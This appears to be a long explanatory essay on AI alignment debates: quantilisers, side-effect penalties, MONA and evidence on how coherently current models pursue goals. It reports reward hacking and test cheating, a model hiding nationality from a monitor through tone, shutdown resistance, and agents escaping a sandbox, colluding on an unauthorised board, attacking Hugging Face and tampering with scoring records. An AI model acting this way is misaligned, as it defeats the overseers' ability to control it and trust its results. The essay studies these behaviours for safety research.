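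Politics could affect when it becomes too late. Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID, though he admitted on reflection that the measures he had listed would require a lot of competent effort. Yudkowsky thought a ban on building AI would require international cooperation on the scale of a world war, including credible threats of military action against former allies. Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, which had little military use. He added that the Soviet Union built an enormous biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons.

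But Shulman also observed that the most advanced chips all depend on one supply chain, which runs through a single Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. This changed Yudkowsky's mind somewhat, and he now thought that controlling AI chips might take an effort like that of the First World War instead of the Second. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world would need between 2 and 10 years to replace them, which Yudkowsky found reasonable. If governments could use the chip supply to turn a two-year lead into a ten-year one, modest contributions would have much longer to add up. But Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to make anywhere near the effort needed to gain much time.

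### The slide and the edge

Time also depends on how AI improves. Yudkowsky discussed this in September 2021 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Tallinn suggested picturing a pit that an AI falls into once it becomes general enough, and they divided the process into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI systems become much more capable as developers use more computing power and train them for longer. At the edge, a system becomes able to keep improving until it is far beyond human intelligence, and the fall is what happens next.

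Yudkowsky expected the slide to take months or perhaps a couple of years, and the fall to take less than years. He was much surer that the edge exists than of where it is. He thought it could not be far above human level, because someone like John von Neumann could probably go over it if he could read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. A system less clever than a human might also go over it, if its parts were easier to test separately.

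Yudkowsky said that his views allowed for, but did not require, a period in which strange, half-capable AI systems affect the world. He compared GPT-3 to a paper aeroplane, and partly accepted an argument he associated with Christiano, that an industry looking for speed will build propeller planes before jets. But he doubted that the AI equivalent of propeller planes would transform the economy first. He expected companies to find it much easier to sell AI companions than to get permission for an AI to build houses.

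Tallinn was puzzled that humans had stayed at the edge for so long. If the drop was steep, evolution might have gone on to produce something far cleverer, instead of leaving humans to accumulate knowledge for about 100,000 years. Yudkowsky offered several explanations, including that humans are going over the edge by creating AI. He also volunteered what he considered the best argument for a slower process, which was that AlphaGo lost a game to the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas an AI that had jumped straight past human level would have won them all.

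Which useful tasks require such planning matters partly because people may get a lot of work done with AI as it gradually improves. Christiano expects AI systems to help with research in small ways well before they can double its pace. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. This doesn't wholly reassure him, because he agrees that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, and that faster alignment research doesn't guarantee a solution.

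In a second set of notes, Soares tried to state why Ngo remained unconvinced. The scenarios in which only dangerous plans can save the world seem to assume that advanced AI arrives very soon, under today's political conditions. Ngo thought the world might look very different by the time it arrives. Soares answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that people imagined suspiciously pleasant changes, such as wiser governments and better cooperation, and hardly ever changes for the worse. Both objections are fair. Ngo's weakens the case for Yudkowsky's confidence that no modest act will be enough, but it doesn't justify counting on one.

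### What would count as evidence?

Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research, while staying much less general than people had thought such work required. He was extending a pattern from games. The algorithm that solved chess, once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning, was essentially useless for real-world tasks, and the systems that beat humans at Go and StarCraft could not do anything else.

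Alignment research is a better test of the dispute than theorem proving. Success at proving theorems can't settle it, because Yudkowsky also allowed that this might come early. If AI systems produced alignment research that independent experts could check and use, but planned badly outside that field, that would support Ngo. It would also support Christiano, who thinks that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. If the systems that did such research well also planned well everywhere else, Yudkowsky's claim that the two abilities have a lot in common would look stronger. Neither result would show whether the research had come soon enough to matter.

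## Can a planner be strong enough to be useful and still be limited?

If a task needs a strong planner, developers might still try to build one that stops when the job is done. Soares (2017) explained why this is harder than it sounds in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagined the broom running a program that looks through the available actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one with the highest expected score it can find. In his slides on the same example, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the broom gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise.

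The broom's expected score under this modest-looking goal is the probability that the cauldron is full. Although extra water earns nothing in itself, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has spare buckets can still improve its score by fetching more in case there is a leak. If each further precaution halves the remaining doubt, the doubt never reaches zero, so there is always another precaution worth taking. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only about 0.001 bits of narrowing, however much the broom disrupts the castle to get there.

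Soares blamed the score for leaving out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and the program for pushing the expected score as high as it can. He wanted a system that would be resourceful within limits but "not try too hard". He also warned that giving the whole system a modest goal might not be enough, because one of its parts, such as a process that manages memory, could be maximising something open-ended.

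### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer is a planner that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as any plan with at least a 99% chance of filling the cauldron. Carrying a few buckets from the well would pass, but so would diverting a river through the workshop. Since both pass, the result depends on how the planner searches. If it considers short, simple plans first, the broom will probably carry buckets. If it considers plans in no particular order and most of those that pass are extreme, the broom will probably do something extreme.

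A machine could satisfy the rule by building a second machine that maximises the chance of a full cauldron. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises this objection while announcing a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for choosing among good plans more safely.

### Quantilisers

Taylor presented her proposal, the quantiliser, at a workshop in 2016. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability and which people have reason to think is fairly safe. The probabilities might reflect how likely a human is to choose each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q (the best tenth for a 0.1-quantiliser), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. If several plans tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them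 in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

Picking at random makes a guarantee possible. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The plans above the cut-off have a total probability of q, so the quantiliser divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Plans below the cut-off get zero. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves, a plan exactly at the cut-off can't exceed the same limit, so for every plan:

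Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

expected harm with the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

Suppose the trusted distribution contains a million equally likely plans, one of which would be a catastrophe. With q = 1/1,000, the quantiliser picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans. Its chance of picking the catastrophic plan is at most one in a thousand, even if that plan scores highest and nobody knows which one it is. With q = 1/1,000,000, the quantiliser always picks the highest-scoring plan, even if it is the catastrophic one, so the bound gives no protection.

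Drawing 1,000 plans from the trusted distribution and carrying out the best one has a similar effect. The catastrophic plan then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn.

Picking from the best thousandth takes about 10 bits of selection, and picking from the best millionth takes about 20. Each extra bit doubles the expected harm that the guarantee allows, so b bits multiply the bound by 2ᵇ. To keep the risk below one in a thousand after 30 bits of selection, the trusted distribution would have to contain no more than about one catastrophe in a trillion.

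This limits how much a quantiliser can help with hard tasks. Suppose people would come up with a good enough plan once in 1,000 attempts. A quantiliser with q = 1/1,000 can find such plans if they score well, and it raises a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe to at most one in a thousand. But if people would come up with a good enough plan only once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion too, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The guarantee is useful only if good enough plans are much more common in the trusted distribution than catastrophic ones. Soares thinks nobody would easily hit on a plan to save the world, and his reasons count against using a quantiliser to find one. The smaller contributions Christiano describes, such as repairing insecure software, suit quantilisers much better.

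The guarantee also covers only one choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. For example, a quantiliser that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Picking the steps of a plan separately creates a different problem. If a quantiliser picks each of 20 steps from the best tenth, a particular sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, or about 66 bits of selection. The whole sequence might be one that nobody would ever have carried out, even if a person would do each step. Choosing one complete plan at the start, including what to do if things go wrong, would avoid this, but Soares expected real systems to replan as they go.

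### What the bound assumes

People have to know that the trusted distribution is safe on average, counting its rare disasters. *When to use quantilization* compares the designer to a teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but should mention the mistakes they often make. A human's ordinary choices may be a reasonable basis for trust when the task is ordinary, but they are weaker evidence about a task no human has attempted.

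A discussion under the same post shows how trust can fail. Suppose a school hires at random from the teachers whose pupils get the best test results. This works if only a limited number of those teachers got their results by teaching to the test, but it fails if every teacher is already exploiting the test as far as possible, because the school then has no honest teachers to choose from.

The derivation also assumed that harm can't be negative. Carey's more general version assumes that the effects missing from the score can make a plan much worse than it looks but only slightly better. If they can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, the guarantee disappears. The trusted distribution may be safe on average only because rare, hidden benefits make up for rare, hidden harms, and the quantiliser might discard the plans with the benefits. In that case only exact imitation has a guarantee.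 If there is a limit to how bad the hidden effects can be, either imitation or taking the top-scoring plan has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer tasks, giving each system a misleading score. One task was to drive a car out of a valley, with a score for being far to the right. Another was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forwards, with a score for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the wrong hill, and the robot leaned over and fell.

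The quantilisers learned to imitate only the best-scoring human games, and did better than the maximisers at what Carey really wanted. In the hopping task, a quantiliser using the best 1% of games also did much better than a system that imitated all the human games, but in pinball and driving the quantilisers did somewhat worse than that system. Carey had only 380 human games of pinball, 901 of driving and 3,835 of hopping. Samples of this size can show whether people often cheat, but they could easily contain no example of a disaster that happens once in a million games.

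Developers already do something related when they train language models on human feedback. They usually penalise the model for moving away from the model they started with, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. But this penalty depends on how much more likely the model's choices have become on average, measured in bits, so one plan can become far more likely while the average stays small. A model could raise a one-in-a-million plan to a 50% chance with an average shift of only about 9 bits, because that plan would gain about 19 bits while all the others lost 1. A quantiliser that used 9 bits of selection couldn't raise the same plan above about one in 2,000.

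### Penalties for side effects

Another way to restrain the broom is to subtract points for changing things. Suppose it loses 0.01 points for wetting the floor. Fetching another bucket to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95% gains only 0.0005 points, so the broom stops. Researchers call measures of such changes "impact measures", and hope to penalise large changes in general without having to list every possible kind of damage.

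A standard difficulty is choosing what to compare the world with when calculating the broom's penalty. If the baseline is the workshop as it was at the start, the broom has a reason to prevent unrelated changes, such as the fire burning down. If the baseline is what would have happened had the broom stood still, the broom has a reason to undo the effects of its own success. Without the broom, the sorcerer would have come home to an empty cauldron and been angry with Mickey. The broom can therefore earn its point by filling the cauldron, then reduce its penalty by hiding the cauldron so that the sorcerer is angry anyway.

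The penalty could exempt the consequences that people want, but then somebody has to specify them. That might be manageable for a task like filling a cauldron. But a pivotal act would change the whole world, and a penalty strict enough to prevent all other large changes would probably prevent the act as well.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers could also limit how far ahead training teaches a system to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method for doing this that they developed at Google DeepMind. Its full name is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of steps, and training credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. A step that looks pointless can therefore earn a lot of credit because of what it makes possible later. With MONA, training credits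 each step only with:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must not base the approval on the step's actual results.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several steps, none of them enough alone, to get a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

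In a programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a task and then code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

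In a loan test, a model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although its rewritten applications hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher whom it was supposed to accept, it described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little disposable income the same figures left her. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality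 didn't affect its decisions.

The monitor may not have taught the model to conceal the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The remaining test used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA and a good forecast, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the forecast less accurate, the agent sometimes had to look more steps ahead to finish the task, but they could still find a number of steps that let it do so without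 blocking the camera.

A variant of the loan test showed that the ban on using results mattered. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a trial run in which a fixed model read the rewritten application and made the decision. The model in training soon learned to pass the nationality to the fixed model through the tone of the text, even though MONA still limited it to one step.

These experiments support one part of the attractor claim, because ordinary training favoured steps that worked together towards a high final score. They also show that developers can weaken this pressure. If a system trained with MONA makes coherent long-term plans, the coherence has to come from the overseer's forecasts or from something the system learned elsewhere. But the language models took only two steps in each test, and all the longer sequences were in a toy grid, so the experiments provide little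 evidence about projects that last for months.

A system trained with MONA will also miss some good plans. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. The system can still surpass its overseers, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one, but it has no incentive to learn strategies whose value they can't see. For current systems, the researchers would rather improve monitoring than use MONA. They offer MONA as preparation for systems far more capable than humans.

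MONA doesn't prevent a system from cheating in a single step. In the programming test, for example, a model could write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. A system still has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is.

### People between the steps

Human overseers can also approve each step while a system is in use. Soares would still count the people and the AI as carrying out one plan, which can be laser-like however many people have to approve it. He is right about that, since many successful organisations review their work at every stage. But review can change which plans go ahead and who chooses their target.

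Mickey could prevent the flood if the broom had to ask before fetching each bucket. He wouldn't have to write down in advance everything he cares about, because he would see that the cauldron was full and say no. His judgement adds information missing from the score, and it helps because he understands what another bucket would do. If an AI proposed a molecular machine that nobody understood, a reviewer might have to rely on the AI's own explanation, and could reject a brilliant design or approve a disastrous one.

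How well a reviewer can block harmful proposals depends largely on what the AI does after a refusal. Suppose the reviewer recognises 95% of them. If the AI drops a proposal once it is refused, one harmful proposal in 20 gets through. If the AI keeps rewording the proposal and the reviewer has the same chance of recognising the harm each time, it takes 20 attempts on average to get through. Retrying makes a long project more reliable, but here it makes the review less effective. An AI trained on the final result has a reason to keep trying. One trained with MONA gains nothing by eventually getting a particular proposal accepted, and can earn just as much approval by proposing something else.

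One limit Yudkowsky suggested was to give an AI a short attention span at first and lengthen it slowly. An AI that can work for only three days at a time would need ten sessions to finish a 30-day project, and people could inspect what it passed from each session to the next. They could also stop lengthening the sessions if they saw something worrying. But a model can sometimes use a longer attention span than it was trained with, as Transformer-XL did. Inspection might also miss something. In the loan test, the model passed information from one step to the next in a short text that its monitor judged harmless.

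Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he expected any alignment method that worked in practice to be "98%" about not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't require. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills people. So he sees limits as most of a workable method, but he thinks a task large enough to save the world would still leave the hardest part unsolved.

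Review also takes time. If a project has 2,000 steps and each takes an hour to judge, one reviewer working 40 hours a week needs 50 weeks, about half the longest lead Yudkowsky expected careful developers to have. Extra reviewers would help only with steps that don't depend on one another. People could review larger steps instead, but they would have to foresee more of the consequences at once, and the AI would have more room to plan within each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as people can evaluate accurately.

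## How coherently do today's AI systems pursue goals?

In September 2021, Soares expected that AI systems built on shallow patterns, like GPT-3, would neither save the world nor destroy it. He expected the serious problems to come after the phase shift to laser-like plans. Yudkowsky likewise doubted that adding more layers to such networks would be enough for general intelligence.

By 2026, language models were using software tools and completing, without help, tasks that take people hours. Researchers studying how coherently these systems pursue goals have measured different things. Some check whether a model fails in the same way each time, or whether its stated preferences are consistent with one another. Others look at how much of its ability it uses for a given goal, how long it keeps pursuing that goal and how it responds to obstacles.

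### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Suppose a station clock is always 10 minutes fast. Another clock is 10 minutes fast half the time and 10 minutes slow the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but passengers can correct for the clock that is always fast by subtracting 10 minutes, and no such rule helps with the other one. Statisticians call the systematic part of an error bias and the random part variance:

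error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research they did for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and calculated the fraction of its error that came from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always fails in the same way and 1 for a model whose failures have no consistent direction. A clock that is 6 minutes fast on average, with readings that typically vary by 8 minutes around that, would score 0.64, because its variance (8² = 64) is 64% of its total error (6² + 8² = 100). The researchers associate bias with an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and variance with something more like an industrial accident.

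The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Because harder questions also take more reasoning, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were considerably less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

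The questions themselves could explain this result, according to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*. Suppose a question about why a bridge collapsed has four possible answers, and only one can be plausibly defended in two lines, but three can be in two pages. Long attempts would then vary more than short ones, whoever was answering. If so, the experiment shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors occur together, but not that long reasoning causes the inconsistency.

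The results for larger models are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

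A LessWrong writer, RobertM, disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had some other goal, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. He also pointed to the paper's results for the Gemma 3 models. As the models got larger, their errors became more consistent on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group.

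His more serious objection was that a fraction doesn't show how large the error is. Suppose a clockmaker improves the clock that scored 0.64 until it is 1 minute fast on average and varies by 2 minutes. Its error falls from 100 to 5, but its incoherence rises to 0.8. Similarly, a very capable AI could score as highly incoherent because it had hardly any systematic error left.

One of the paper's authors, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that the word "coherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. But an author also defended the main result, calling the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors "extremely robust". The author argued that developers work hard to reduce a model's total error, and much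 less on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance, so it is useful to know what a powerful model's remaining failures will look like.

Soares called a plan clumsy if its own steps undo one another. The experiments compare one attempt with the next, so their measure doesn't directly test his distinction. Ten attempts could each follow a well-organised plan and still go wrong in ten different ways. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three types of failure with different causes and remedies.

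When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and start again. However, they expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect. Course correction, in which a system notices and reverses departures from its target, is one of these.

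Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. Soares had a similar worry about the free parameter.

### What models say they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences are coherent. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. The function fit the choices of more capable models better, and they concluded that value systems emerge in models without anyone designing them.

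This is some evidence for the attractor claim, since nobody set out to make the answers consistent. But choosing between two sentences is very different from carrying out a plan, and a model forced to choose will give an answer even when it has no settled preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' answers to surveys about values were unstable when the format of the questions changed. A preference that disappears when the question's format changes is unlikely to guide a long project. Even a stable preference might not affect the model's actions, just as a person who consistently tells pollsters they would pay more for local vegetables may still buy the cheap ones.

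### Using the ability one has

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, co-wrote the paper.

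Some researchers use smaller tasks to estimate a model's abilities, then test whether it uses them in a larger task that needs several at once. Suppose a model weighs parcels accurately when that is its only task, and researchers estimate from this and similar tests that it should load a van correctly 90% of the time. If it manages only 60% because it stops weighing after the first few parcels, it counts as less goal-directed, since it didn't use an ability it had. A model that loads the van badly because it can't read the scales doesn't count as less goal-directed for that reason.

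On four main tasks, most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly similar from task to task, and prompts that urged them to try harder made only a moderate difference. These results give some support to Ngo's view that a system can understand a lot without pursuing goals very hard, at least for models available in early 2025. A low score isn't always a fault. The family that refuses to speed on its way to the wedding would lose points on a test like this, and Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on not using every available means.

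### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep a simple business going. A model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, so if a model fails over a long run, the difficulty of the individual jobs is probably not the cause.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when a model's working memory filled up, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain them. These runs resemble Soares's clumsy plans because their steps are sensible individually but don't add up to a working business.

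Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts for a simulated year, and an "Arena" version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the idea to vending operations at several sites. It starts from the premise that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model might make money because it planned its stock well, or because it found one profitable drink early and kept reordering it. So a good result in a year-long simulation is evidence that a model can avoid ruinous mistakes, but not necessarily that it can plan a year ahead.

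### Hours of work, and how to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled human takes. In late 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

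In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different results. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model sometimes accessed information about the answers that the task was supposed to hide.

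| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are designed to take a human 16 hours or more, so even a model that never cheated would be hard to measure in this range. METR thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors, judging by other test scores and the long-term trend.

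How to count a cheat depends on what one wants to know. Someone who wants software written should count it as a failure. For the dispute about plans, a successful cheat is evidence that the model can reach a target, in this case a high score, by a route nobody offered it. But it isn't evidence of 270 hours of planning. If a task takes a human 20 hours and the model finds a shortcut in 10 minutes, the model has avoided the long project.

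Longer horizons also do not necessarily mean deeper plans. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a ruinous mistake in each piece of work that would take a person an hour. A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes then corresponds to a 23% chance per hour, and a horizon of 11.3 hours to about 6%. As one would expect from Shulman's remark about small gains in reliability, a model that made about a quarter as many ruinous mistakes would have a horizon four times as long without planning differently.

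### Switching a model off in the middle of a task

In Soares's account, a good plan treats shutdown like any other obstacle. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether current models do this. The researchers gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, even when told not to. With some combinations of model and prompt, this happened in up to 97% of runs.

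After Palisade published its first results, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which mattered more. The models they tested complied when told that allowing the shutdown took priority. In Palisade's later tests, wording and emphasis also made a large difference. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their most important instructions.

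These models are unlikely to have had a stable goal of staying switched on, because one clearer sentence should not have removed such a goal. But Soares's argument doesn't require a wish to survive. The neighbour who has lost his car keys looks for another way to the wedding because he wants to get there by three, not because he cares about keys. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish some arithmetic is doing something similar on a small scale.

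Good behaviour in these tests wouldn't have reassured Yudkowsky much. In November 2021, he mocked an imaginary paper showing that a system doesn't learn to avoid shutdown if it can't plan for new situations and never encounters shutdowns in training. He thought such results would not carry over to powerful planners. In his view, a model may let people switch it off during a maths quiz simply because the quiz doesn't require it to plan far enough ahead.

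### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking evidence of persistence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models were supposed to solve a set of security exercises called ExploitGym in an environment isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round that isolation, communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and it argues in its technical report that the protections in its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe.

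Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and describe the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked on every exercise, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and even tried to tamper with its records. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, shared their work on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

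Early accounts gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for the answers to the exercises in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it was exploring what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. By August, Wijk and colleagues had concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were aiming for a good test result, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

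This looks a lot like Soares's description of a plan that works. When one route failed, the agents looked for others, and their separate efforts added up over several days. OpenAI's limits became obstacles for them to get past. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested under the post that no special motive was necessary, because a system that tries very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever is judging the result.

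Some 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, although many of them may never have considered it. A comment on the investigators' report quotes an agent that declined to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious.

The incident also tests an idea from the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI*. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a co-author wrote that if a model's errors are mostly random, any goal it wasn't trained to pursue will probably vary between copies and over time. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI pursued much the same goal for days. But the paper's experiments used separate attempts, whereas these agents could read one another's messages, so one agent's discovery could set the direction for the rest. The co-author also made an exception for goals that faulty training rewards, and wanting a high score may well be such a goal. The incident therefore doesn't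 refute the idea, but it shows how much harm goals that fall under the exception could do.

OpenAI largely controlled what outsiders know about these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. OpenAI also redacted parts of their report, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

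### Why the measures disagree

An AI system can be persistent within one task and inconsistent across tasks. Suppose an assistant books restaurants for a busy office. On Monday it phones 14 places to find a table for six and chooses the cheapest. On Tuesday it phones another 11 and chooses the quietest, and no one can find a reason for the change. The assistant would seem very goal-directed to someone who studied only Monday's calls, but comparing the two bookings would show no stable preference.

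So a high score on one of these measures leaves a lot open:

| Measure | What the researchers compare | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors (Hägele and colleagues) | Repeated attempts at one task | Whether the model has the wrong goal or lacks a skill |
| Consistent preferences (Mazeika and colleagues) | Answers to many choices | Whether the model acts on its answers |
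| Goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | Results on a task and the abilities the model has | Whether it keeps the goal when the task ends |
| Time horizon (METR) | Success on tasks of different lengths | Whether it planned ahead or made fewer mistakes |

A model might also hide its aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as models improve, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore examines what a model represents internally as well as what it does. METR similarly found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

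### The expectations of 2021, five years later

Soares argues that an AI's ability to reach a target guarantees nothing about what the target is, and the evidence so far supports this well. GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were resourceful in pursuing a score, but this didn't make them respect what the testers wanted. The shutdown experiments fit this pattern more loosely, because the models' behaviour depended so much on the wording of their instructions.

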